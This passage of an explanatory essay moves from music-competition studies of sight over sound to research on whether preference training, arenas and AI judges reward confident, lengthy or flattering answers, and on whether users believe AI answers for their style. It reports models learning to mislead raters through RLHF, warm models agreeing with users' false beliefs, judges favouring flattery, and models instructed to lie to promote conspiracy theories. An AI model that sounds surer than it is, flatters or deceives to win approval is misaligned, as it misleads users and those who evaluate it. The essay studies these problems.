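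In *Sight-over-sound effect depends on interaction between evaluators' musical experience*, Samma, Honda and Fujii (2025) tried to remove many of these differences. They made ten sets of clips from Japanese high school brass band competitions. Each set had three bands playing the same part of the same piece, filmed from similar angles, and one of the three had gone on to the national competition. All three had won gold awards in the regional round, so they were probably close in skill.

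The 301 participants picked the successful band 40.9% of the time from silent video, 35.6% from sound and 35.5% from video with sound. Only silent video was significantly better than chance. The three formats did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.07), so Samma and colleagues conclude that the effect was absent in the sample as a whole. That conclusion is too strong, because the silent-video rate was slightly higher than in Mehr and colleagues' successful replication, which had more participants.

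Their results also varied with musical experience:

| Participants | Sound only | Video with sound | Silent video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 171 brass band players | 39.4% | 36.6% | 37.1% |
| 78 other musicians | 29.4% | 31.6% | 49.5% |
| 52 non-musicians | 35.7% | 37.9% | 43.2% |

Samma and colleagues report the sight-over-sound effect only among musicians who were not brass band players. But only 18 non-musicians saw silent video, far too few to conclude that non-musicians don't show the effect. The result for brass band players is more interesting, since they did better than chance from sound alone. Samma and colleagues point out that Tsay had orchestral musicians judge pianists. Her professionals may have done no better than novices because they were experts in a different instrument.

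Vogt and colleagues matched violinists even more closely. They used semi-final performances from four international competitions, in which the eventual winner and two rivals had played the same passage and been filmed in a similar way. The clips lasted 16 to 25 seconds, long enough for a complete musical phrase. Each of the 104 participants judged two competitions from video with sound and judged the other two twice, once from silent video and once from sound alone.

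Participants picked the winner 50.5% of the time from silent video, 35.1% from sound alone and 38.0% from video with sound. Their accuracy with silent video was significantly higher than chance and significantly higher than with either other format. Differences in the music and the camera work can't easily explain this result, so it contradicts Mehr and colleagues' prediction. Some viewers may have recognised a winner who later became well known, but they could also have done so from video with sound, where they did little better than chance.

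As with the brass bands, expertise may help when it matches the instrument. Professional violinists and violists did better from sound alone than people who had never played either instrument. Only six of these professionals took part, so other researchers need to repeat this with a larger group.

Results from only four competitions depend heavily on chance. If all viewers had the same taste, and it were unrelated to the jury's, they would pick at least two of the four winners by luck 41% of the time. With ten competitions, they would pick at least five winners 21% of the time. Adding more viewers would not change these odds, because they would all make the same choices.

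The risk is smaller than this because real viewers disagree with one another. Mehr and colleagues also found that their results with Tsay's clips were consistent across sets. Reassuringly, viewers of silent video beat chance with three separate collections of clips, one mainly from piano competitions, one from brass band competitions and one from violin competitions. People can probably pick the winner somewhat better than chance from silent video when soloists are close in skill. The size of the advantage and how far it extends to ensembles are much less certain.

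### Why would people do worse than chance with sound?

In Tsay's experiments with soloists, people who heard six seconds of music picked the winner only 20.5 to 28.8% of the time. Random guessing would have been right about a third of the time, so listeners tended to prefer the sound of players who had lost.

One possible explanation is that finalists who sound worse tend to look better. A player who is weaker in one respect can only reach the final by being stronger in the other, so the two marks may be negatively correlated among finalists even if they are unrelated among musicians in general. With variances of 1 for sound and 2 for sight:

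covariance of score with sound = 1 + *r* × √2

Here *r* is the correlation between the finalists' marks for sound and sight. If *r* is below −0.71, the covariance is negative, so players with higher scores tend to sound worse. That would require a very strong trade-off between sound and sight.

Differences in taste could also make sound less useful. A reader commenting on Overcoming Bias suggested that individual listeners prefer different styles of playing, and that a jury averages these preferences out. This might explain why one listener does no better than chance, but not why listeners as a group do worse.

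An unlucky choice of competitions is a simpler explanation for the worse-than-chance results. For soloists, these results all come from overlapping material. Mehr and colleagues' first experiment and Chiba and colleagues' closely matched piano pairs used Tsay's clips, and Mehr and colleagues' second experiment used many of the same musicians or competitions. In Tsay's first ensemble experiment, people who heard only sound also did worse than chance, but in her second, which used the same clips, they did not. People who heard only sound were right 35.6% of the time with the new brass band clips and 35.1% with the new violin clips, about what guessing would give. So listeners probably don't generally prefer the losers. Six seconds may be too short for most people to hear which of several excellent pianists is best.

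### What does a correct answer mean?

In these experiments, an answer counted as correct if it matched the competition jury's verdict. The juries had both seen and heard the players. A high success rate from silent video therefore shows that something visible helps to predict the verdict, but not that the wrong player won. In lens model terms, the experiments connect a visible cue with the jury's judgement, but they don't measure the cue's validity as a sign of good playing.

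The verdicts are also uncertain. In the extracts on Overcoming Bias, Tsay puts the average agreement between expert judges at 67%. The Incidental Economist's *How we judge musical performances* quotes her saying that even expert judges show a relative lack of consensus about who should win. If a different jury might have chosen a different winner, even someone with an excellent ear couldn't match every verdict.

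Tsay told WGBH's *How to win that music competition* (2013) that the original judges had "heavily overweighted visual information at the expense of sound". We can't tell whether they did without knowing how much weight visual information deserved. In the calculation above, sight predicted the finalists' scores better than sound did, even though the jury weighted the two equally.

The same comment on Overcoming Bias draws a comparison with chess. Most observers can't find fault with the moves in a championship game, so in theory they might predict the winner better from the players' faces during the first ten moves than from the moves themselves. That wouldn't mean the players' expressions decided the game. A pianist's movements might likewise reveal that a performance is going well without influencing the jury.

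Tsay also told the Harvard Gazette (2013) that visual information seemed to override sound even for professionals. Her own results for people given video with sound fit this poorly. If they had relied mainly on what they saw, they should have succeeded about as often as people given silent video, but their success rate was closer to the rate for sound alone in both of her solo experiments that tested all three formats. Vogt and colleagues found the same, but the rate for video with sound was closer to the rate for silent video in Mehr and colleagues' first experiment and in Tsay's comparison of orchestras. Still, people often seem to pay a good deal of attention to the music when they can hear it, even if a few seconds of it don't help them pick the winner.

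An article in The Conversation therefore calls it "profoundly misleading" to conclude that people judge music primarily by sight. Most people may judge most performances by sound, and rely on what they see when the choice is hard. This explanation fits the evidence on small differences better than Tsay's broader claim does.

Other experiments give more direct evidence that sight influences people's ratings. Samma and colleagues cite work by Behne and Wöllner in which people rated a performance differently when the video changed but the sound stayed the same. Wilbiks and Yi describe an experiment by Griffiths and Reay that combined the video from one performance with the sound from another. People preferred a professional's video with an amateur's sound to the reverse. Platz and Kopiez pooled 15 studies, with 1,298 participants, and found that people rated performances about half a standard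 deviation higher when they could see as well as hear them.

Whether this influence is a mistake depends on what the jury is supposed to reward. A concert promoter has reason to care how a pianist moves, because the audience will be watching, but a record company looking for someone to make audio recordings does not. Tsay herself said that passion, involvement and creativity are part of a good performance, and that people can pick them up better by sight. If she is right, viewers of silent video can see part of what makes a performance good.

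Movement can also be a sign of how well someone is playing. Wilbiks and Yi give the example of a long bow stroke, which may go with fluid playing, although a listener should be able to hear the fluidity too. But more movement isn't always better. Vogt and colleagues describe research by Moura and colleagues that tested two musical excerpts with five degrees of movement. Ratings rose with the amount of movement for one excerpt, but for the other the particular gestures seemed to matter more than the amount. A player who adds dramatic movement may gain nothing, even with a jury that values what it sees.

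A jury that listened from behind a screen, as some orchestras do at auditions, would be a better standard for these experiments. If people watching silent video could also pick that jury's winners, the visible passion would be a sign of better-sounding playing. If they could pick only the winners chosen by juries who saw the players, those juries were either rewarding the visual side of the performance on purpose or being swayed by it without noticing. Asking the jurors might not settle which, since most of Tsay's professionals also believed that sound mattered most to them.

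## Does training reward AI answers for sounding right?

After a language model (the type of AI system behind chatbots) has learned to produce text, its developers usually show people pairs of answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then train the model to write the kind of answer that people choose. If people choose answers partly for how they sound, the model will also learn to write answers that sound right.

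### How a rater's taste reaches the system

Developers can't ask people about every answer a system writes during training, so they train a second model to predict what people would say. This is the preference model, also called a reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the usual method. The preference model gives each answer a score, and the developers adjust it until the scores fit people's choices as closely as possible:

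probability that people choose A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores should each win half the time, and an answer that leads by one point should win 73% of the time. The developers then train the AI system to write high-scoring answers.

A small example shows how a preference for confident answers gets through. Suppose half of the raters can check the facts and always choose the right answer. The other half can't, and choose the surer-sounding answer 80% of the time. When the right answer also sounds surer, it wins 90% of comparisons (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8). When the wrong answer sounds surer, the right one wins only 60% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). If the preference model gives separate points for being right and for sounding sure, those points must satisfy:

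points for being right + points for sounding sure = ln(90 / 10) = 2.2

points for being right − points for sounding sure = ln(60 / 40) = 0.4

Being right is therefore worth 1.3 points and sounding sure is worth 0.9. A system that knows the answer can get both, but one that doesn't can reliably get only the 0.9 for its tone, so training pushes it to sound sure even when it doesn't know the answer.

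The example makes the favorable assumption that the preference model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If it can't, and the more confident answer is right in half of the pairs, the model can learn only that the more confident answer wins 65% of the time. It then gives 0.6 points for a confident tone and no points for being right.

### What do people reward?

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave five language models hidden instructions about how to write. One instruction was to sound authoritative and knowledgeable, and another was to sound cautious, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Crowdworkers marked which answers contained factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves:

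| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers had been told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they reported far fewer errors than the researchers found. The researchers checked only about 300 answers, spread over five kinds of instruction, so their percentages are imprecise. Cautious answers were also shorter, which left less room for mistakes. Even so, the crowdworkers thought the authoritative answers were the most accurate, while the researchers found the most errors in them.

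Other crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the answers, and their ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed. Hosking and his co-authors point out that assertiveness may raise the ratings, but good answers may also seem more assertive. In a related experiment, factual errors lowered the quality ratings much less than refusals to answer did. That may matter for hedging, because the instruction to sound cautious raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%.

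Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) raised people's approval of a model's answers by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely made the answers more correct. On questions about long reading passages, people with three minutes per question accepted 41 to 47% of the model's wrong answers before the training and 65 to 70% after it.

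People don't seem to mark down every kind of caution. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 answers from 21 models, which 1,396 people had rated on a 100-point scale in late 2023. They compared answers to the same question and estimated how much the rating changed when a feature rose by one standard deviation:

| Feature of the answer | Change in rating (points) |
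|---|---|
| Length | +5.6 |
| Relevance to the question | +3.7 |
| Lists and headings | +1.9 |
| Words of caution | +0.05 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.1 |

Warnings and caveats made almost no difference, while refusals and disclaimers lowered an answer's rating by about two points. If this holds more widely, a system may gain little by dropping an occasional caveat but a good deal by always giving an answer. These effects are modest, since ratings of different answers to the same question typically spanned 52 points, and all twelve features in the analysis together accounted for only about 6% of the variation.

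Before rating any answers, participants said that helpfulness and factual accuracy mattered most to them in an AI system's answers, scoring both at about 89 out of 100. They weren't asked how much length mattered. But they rated longer answers as more factual and informative, while the density of names and numbers in an answer had almost no relation to how factual it seemed. Raters who want accuracy can therefore still reward length, if they treat it as a sign of accuracy. Chen and colleagues didn't check the facts in the answers, so some of the longer ones may have been more informative.

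### Votes in a public arena

On some websites, known as arenas, anyone can put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. The votes produce a public ranking of the models. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied about 127,000 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They estimated how each feature of an answer changed its odds of winning, holding constant which models were competing and the other features they measured. The last column shows what each effect would do to an even contest:

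| One standard deviation more of | Change in odds of winning | Chance of winning, if otherwise 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary variety | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| Bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| Headings | +6.8% | 51.6% |
| Emoji | +3.3% | 50.8% |
| Lists | +1.7% | 50.4% |

The effect of lists is too small to distinguish from zero. The other effects are hard to separate because long answers also tend to have more headings and bold text. When Zilinskas and colleagues considered only formatting, bold text appeared to raise the odds by about 20%.

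Bold text raised a model's odds of winning by 16% when people voted after a single question, but by only 3% when they had exchanged several messages with the models first. People may rely less on formatting once they have seen more of what a model can do. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, and those who do may be more careful readers to begin with.

Small advantages can add up in a ranking, so some arenas publish an adjusted version. The usual ranking gives each model a rating that predicts how often it will beat each of the others. The adjusted version adds terms for style to the same formula:

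log odds that A beats B = rating of A − rating of B + weight × (A's bold text − B's bold text) + …

The votes determine the ratings and the weights together. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and typically uses two standard deviations more bold text. With the weight from the French votes, the extra bold multiplies A's odds by 1.11² = 1.23. Without it, the odds would be 1.5 / 1.23 = 1.22 to 1, so the adjusted ratings imply that A would win 55% of the time if both used the same amount of bold.

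Adjusting for all the features at once moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. Compar:IA's own website adjusts only for length and formatting. In July 2026, that adjustment raised OpenAI's GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and lowered Mistral Medium, a French model, from 2nd to 28th.

The adjusted ranking is not necessarily more accurate, because a better model may also organise its answers better, and a longer answer may be more complete. In that case, the adjustment removes credit for real quality. Zilinskas and colleagues tested this by comparing the rankings with seven benchmarks, standard tests of ability that don't depend on anyone's taste. Adjusting only for formatting made the ranking match all seven slightly worse, although none of the differences was statistically significant. The match should have improved if the arena's voters had simply been falling for style. On the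 broadest benchmark, the correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after adjusting for everything.

This is a good reason not to treat style as pure noise. It is weaker evidence that voters are right to reward style, because the broadest comparison covered only 38 models and left out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, which moved so far on the website. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to change an answer's style without changing its content.

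### Preference models and AI judges

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested how five features of an answer affect whether people and AI models prefer it: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, a language model wrote two versions of an answer to each of 100 questions, one with more of the feature than the other. Three people, four preference models and three AI judges then chose between the versions. AI judges are general-purpose language models that researchers use in place of people to compare answers.

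The preference models disagreed with the majority of people on 39% of the pairs, compared with about 50% expected by chance. They did worst on jargon and vagueness, where they disagreed more than half the time. On average, more of a feature such as jargon made people slightly less likely to choose an answer (a correlation of −0.12) but made a preference model more likely to score it higher (+0.36).

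The preference models favored lists about as much as people did, and they favored flattery no more than people did. The AI judges, however, chose the more flattering version about 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

Some of these biases probably came from the training data. In a sample of that data, when only one of two answers used a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was only 54.4%, yet the preference models came to favor jargon strongly. Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the models on extra examples in which the answer with the unwanted feature was marked as worse. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39% to 33% overall, with large improvements for jargon and vagueness. It rose slightly for lists and flattery, which the models had not overvalued before the retraining.

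Their list did not include a confident tone. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested this along with eleven other possible biases. They started with pairs of answers that people had already compared, then had a language model rewrite them so that the worse answer sounded surer and the better one less so. They did the same with length, attractive formatting and other features. The table gives the share of a judge's correct choices that became wrong after the rewriting:

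| Judge | Confident tone | Length | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35% | 66% | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6% | 11% | 22% |
| o4-mini | 10% | 31% | 14% |
| Prometheus 7B (specialised judge) | 68% | 51% | 53% |
| Selene 8B (specialised judge) | 44% | 24% | 48% |
| Skywork Reward V2 8B (preference model) | 6% | 16% | 20% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models resist these biases better than models specially trained as judges. Size may explain much of the difference, since the specialised judges they tested were small. Across all twelve biases, a small general-purpose model, Qwen3 8B, changed 22% of its correct choices, close to Selene's 24%. Skywork is no larger than Selene but did much better, which suggests that good training data can make up for small size.

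These percentages exaggerate the effect of bias on the best judges, because some choices also changed from wrong to right. Over all the tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, so its accuracy fell only from 84% to 82%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell from 69% to 48%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) looked for differences between people and AI judges without deciding in advance what to test. They had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash choose between about 27,700 pairs of answers that people had also compared, leaving out questions with a single correct answer. A program then searched for features that distinguished the chosen answers from the rejected ones, after allowing for length.

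All three AI judges tended to choose answers that stressed concrete structures and measurable processes, while people tended to choose answers that were more flexible and open to uncertainty. An AI judge may therefore penalise an honest "it depends" more than a person would. GPT-5.1 and Claude also favoured refusals of harmful requests more than people did. On Reddit questions about academic life, GPT-5.1 preferred longer, more formal replies than people did. It agreed with Reddit users on only about 30% of academic and legal questions. Random choices would have agreed on about half, so GPT-5.1 and the users must have favoured quite different kinds of reply.

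### Does it help to warn an AI judge?

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tried two simple remedies. One was to warn the judge about a particular bias before it compared the answers. The other was to have it review its first decision for signs of that bias and then decide again. In each of these tests, the wrong answer had the attractive feature and the right one didn't:

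| Judge | Feature of the wrong answer | Correct without help | With a warning | After self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Confident wording | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| | Formatting | 98% | 97% | 98% |
| | Invented citations | 79% | 91% | 84% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Confident wording | 92% | 96% | 96% |
| | Formatting | 95% | 95% | 97% |
| | Invented citations | 71% | 83% | 82% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Confident wording | 93% | 96% | 96% |
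| | Formatting | 91% | 91% | 96% |
| | Invented citations | 51% | 75% | 66% |

Confident wording hardly misled these judges. But the questions came from a well-known public test of common misconceptions, so the judges may already have known many of the answers and had less need to rely on wording. The results are weak evidence of how an AI judge would treat a confident claim that it couldn't check.

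Invented citations misled the judges far more, and the warning helped most against them. Self-review was less effective because Claude often recognised that a citation was fake and the claim false, but still concluded that its original choice had not been biased. It corrected 28 of its 106 mistakes through self-review, compared with 62 when warned in advance.

These tests may make the remedies look better than they are. The more confident answer was always wrong, so a judge that always picked the more hesitant answer would have scored 100%. The tests by Zhou and colleagues have the same weakness. One judge they trained to resist the biases became more accurate on the rewritten pairs (77%) than on the original ones (72%). It may have learned to distrust confidence and polish even in good answers. A better test would also include pairs in which the confident answer is right.

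### How well calibrated are the resulting models?

If training rewards a sure tone, it should make models overconfident. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six openly available models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. They used multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and measured the average gap between the probability a model gave to an answer and how often such answers were right. These are the results for the larger model in each of three families:

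| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration gap before | Calibration gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 6 points | 11 points |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 4 points | 14 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 10 points | 25 points |

The models got more answers right but became worse at judging which ones were right. The comparison doesn't show that human raters caused this change, because it covers all the stages of chatbot training together. However, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite research by Leng and others, who found that preference models often gave higher scores to confident answers whether or not they were correct.

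They also found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. They put the same answer in either the chatbot's or the user's part of a conversation, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. On average, confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was in the chatbot's part, depending on how the question was worded. When the models gave their confidence as a percentage, the gap was under 2 points for the larger Llama model and 35 points for the larger Qwen model.

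The researchers inserted all four options in turn, including the wrong ones, instead of letting the models choose, so the extra confidence can't have come from the models' reasoning. The models were better calibrated when the answer seemed to come from the user, so a chatbot asked "are you sure?" about its own reply is likely to be overconfident.

All six of these models are older and smaller than the leading systems of late 2026. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) gives a small illustration with newer models. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, answered an exam question about happiness. Each model had to match the answers to the students and state its confidence. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

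| Model | Correct | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% |

The most confident model was the least accurate, and for five of the six models, confidence didn't indicate which of the model's own answers were right. The models also seem to have been misled by writing style, since the 17-year-old wrote in formal, hedged sentences and several models usually judged the writer to be an adult. However, Lee chose the three answers because they go against stereotype, and a trick question will make most judges look overconfident. The table can't show how well calibrated these models are in general, but it does show that newer models can differ greatly on the same task, and that one of them was much less confident than its accuracy warranted.

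Overconfidence can also arise without human raters. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes training small models on mathematics problems with known answers. Models rewarded only for correct answers ended up the most overconfident. This makes sense, because the reward is the same whether the model claims to be 60% or 99% sure.

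Models ended up well calibrated when their rewards also depended on the squared gap between their stated confidence and the outcome. Exaggerating confidence lowers a model's score under such a rule, as it did for the overconfident stock adviser. But the rule works only if someone knows which answers were right, so a developer can apply it to mathematics problems but not to the many questions judged only by raters who can't check the answers.

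## Do people believe AI answers because of how they sound?

A chatbot that sounds too confident does harm only if people believe it. In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher Magnus argues that the methods we use to decide whether to believe more familiar sources of information don't carry over easily to chatbots.

Whether to rely on a system in general is a separate decision from whether to believe a particular answer. Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time and sounds equally sure every time. Someone who believes everything it writes will be right 95% of the time, which may be far better than they could do alone, but they can't use its tone to tell which answers are wrong.

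In some experiments, the AI gives only wrong answers. These experiments can show that a style makes people believe falsehoods, but not that it makes them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the same style might make right answers more believable too.

### Eloquent and wrong

Communication scientists in the Netherlands found that users rated an eloquent AI system that gave wrong information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers, according to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*.

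Users may have noticed and valued correct answers even though they gave the eloquent wrong system and the curt correct one the same score. Suppose they would have given a third system, both curt and wrong, 3 points out of 5. If eloquence raised that rating to 3.5, correctness must have raised it by the same amount, because the other two systems scored the same. In that case, users did respond to correctness, but good writing was enough to make up for wrong answers.

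Eloquent answers may seem truer because they are easier to read, as repeated statements do. Or users may take good writing as a sign of a capable system, as Oppenheimer's readers judged an author's intelligence from the prose. The second explanation seems at least as likely, since there is little reliable evidence that being easy to read makes a statement seem truer, except when the ease comes from repetition.

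### A conversational manner

In an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, people found false health information more credible when a chatbot gave it in a more conversational style. McVerry (2026) describes the study in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, written for Penn State University, where Sundar works. The researchers told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent the chatbot one question from a prepared list and got false information back. In one answer, the chatbot claimed that ginger could be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

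Liao and Sundar found that a conversational chatbot weakened people's usual belief that machines lack human qualities such as intuition. The chatbot's manner may justify that change, but it isn't evidence that a claim about ginger is true.

They also tested ways to make people more sceptical. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. A second group could click a button to check whether evidence supported the answer, a third had to click it before going on, and a fourth had no such help. The icon alone made no difference. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims. Nearly half of the participants who could choose whether to check did so.

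People who click an optional button may already have doubts, so comparing them with people who don't click can exaggerate the effect of checking. The compulsory button is a better test because everyone in that group had to use it. Because all the information was false, the experiment couldn't show whether the tool also reassures people about true answers, as a good one should.

Other experiments on a chatbot's manner have had mixed results. Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, agree with Liao and Sundar. But Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, gave people a difficult quiz and found that a polite chatbot made them less likely to accept its false answers. The German science news service idw describes an experiment with a chatbot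 that addressed people by name and referred to earlier conversations. People thought it was especially benevolent and competent, and were more willing to use it and share personal information with it. But they did not trust it significantly more overall or rate its integrity significantly higher. The results needn't conflict, because the first chatbot was chatty, the second polite and the third personal. But they don't support a general rule that people believe a friendlier chatbot more.

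A friendly manner can accompany less accurate answers. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) reports that models trained to be warm had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as giving medical advice and correcting conspiracy claims. They were also about 40% more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. Accuracy fell most when users expressed sadness or other emotions.

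If that pattern is common, warmth is a sign that an answer is less likely to be correct. Suppose a model gets 20% of medical questions wrong in its ordinary version and 40% wrong in its warm version. A user who notices the warmth should lower their confidence in an answer from 80% to 60%. If people respond to warmth as Liao and Sundar's participants responded to a conversational style, they will become more confident instead.

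### How sure the AI says it is

People give more weight to a human adviser who sounds confident, at least until they learn whether the adviser was right. They may not treat AI systems the same way, and asking them how much they trust a chatbot might not show whether they do.

When people in Sah and colleagues' experiment couldn't check an adviser, the adviser's confidence had a much larger effect on how far they followed the advice than on how credible they rated the adviser. A chatbot's "I'm not certain" might likewise change how far people follow its answer while barely changing how credible they say the chatbot is.

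Even an honest statement of confidence may not improve people's decisions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which an AI system displayed a confidence score. The scores led people to trust the system about as much as they should, but didn't make their decisions more accurate, because people couldn't tell which of the answers with a given score were wrong.

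A confidence score can still help someone whose own answer would sometimes be better than the AI system's. If the system is 50% sure of its answer and the user would be right 60% of the time alone, the user should ignore the system on that question. But people and AI systems often find the same questions hard. If the user would be right only 40% of the time on questions where the system is 50% sure, they should follow the system anyway, so the score doesn't affect their decision.

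Users of ordinary chatbots mostly see prose without a confidence score. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared models' confidence in their answers with how likely users thought the answers were to be right. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, users overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations. A model can assign a low probability to its answer and still give an explanation that doesn't reveal this to the user.

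### Explanations and arguments

Kim and others (2025), cited by Palod and colleagues, found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Explanations might still help users catch mistakes, since a bad answer often needs a bad argument. People relied less on wrong answers when the model's explanation was inconsistent or when it gave sources.

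Palod and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation. Their participants were high school graduates who knew enough science to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problems, which came from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each person saw eight answers from a model called DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly. There were five groups of 25 people:

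| What people saw besides the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66% | 51% | 15 points |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 21 points |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

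The "reasoning" is text that the model produces before its final answer. Makers of leading chatbots usually show users only a summary of it.

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the AI's full reasoning accepted right answers 15 percentage points more often than people who saw only the answer, and accepted wrong answers no more often. Overall, they judged as accurately as people who saw two-sided arguments. Even one-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers much more than of wrong ones. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments really help people tell the difference.

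The paper's introduction also says that reasoning and one-sided arguments increased "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But in the results, this share was highest (47%) when people saw no explanation and was 41% to 44% in the other groups.

The groups were also too small for a ranking. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements, so each difference in the last column has a margin of error of roughly 14 points. The apparent advantage of the best explanations over no explanation could therefore be due to chance.

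A more striking result concerns which explanations people found helpful. The last column here isn't in the paper but follows from its figures:

| Explanation | Answers people accepted | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning, "helpful" | 87% | 55% |
| Full reasoning, "not helpful" | 36% | 44% |
| Summary, "helpful" | 77% | 52% |
| Summary, "not helpful" | 25% | 47% |

An explanation that people rated as helpful was at best a weak sign that the answer was right, yet people accepted far more of the answers that came with one. In lens model terms, cue use was much greater than cue validity. However, people rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have rejected an answer for other reasons and then rated its explanation as unhelpful.

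In a conversation, a model can keep adding arguments and reply to objections. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. The researchers instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The model could substantially raise or lower people's belief, with no consistent advantage for the truth. People whose chatbot promoted the theory rated it as more informative and collaborative than those whose chatbot argued against it, and they reported more trust in AI.

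People were somewhat sensitive to the truth. Arguments against the theory produced more of the very large changes in belief, and they greatly improved participants' mock social media posts, while arguments for it had little effect on the posts. Promoting the theories also seems to have required falsehoods, since the models became far less persuasive when the researchers told them to use only accurate information. That instruction should have mattered much less if a confident, fluent style had been enough to persuade people.

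### Would users do better to accept everything?

The answers in Palod and colleagues' experiment were right only half the time, so accepting all of them was no better than tossing a coin. With a more accurate system the sums are very different. If *p* is the share of the system's answers that are right, then:

share of correct judgements = *p* × share of right answers accepted + (1 − *p*) × share of wrong answers rejected

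The next table applies the acceptance rates from the experiment to systems of different accuracy:

| How the user decides | AI right 50% of the time | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| Judges each answer alone | 53% | 57% | 60% |
| Judges each answer with the full reasoning | 60% | 68% | 74% |
| Judges each answer with arguments for and against | 60% | 64% | 67% |

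Users who accept every answer do nothing to separate right answers from wrong ones, but with the most accurate system they do much better than users who try to. A highly accurate model can therefore be well worth trusting on average even if nothing about its manner helps users spot its mistakes. When users say that a chatbot has served them well, their reports are evidence of its accuracy but may not show that they can catch its errors.

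Real users would probably accept more answers if they knew that the system was nearly always right, so the last column understates how well people do when they judge for themselves. The table also weights both kinds of mistake equally. Out of 1,000 answers from the 95% system, a user who reads the full reasoning would reject about 238 right answers to catch 23 of the 50 wrong ones. That is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which might be true for a drug dose but is unlikely to be true for a quiz.

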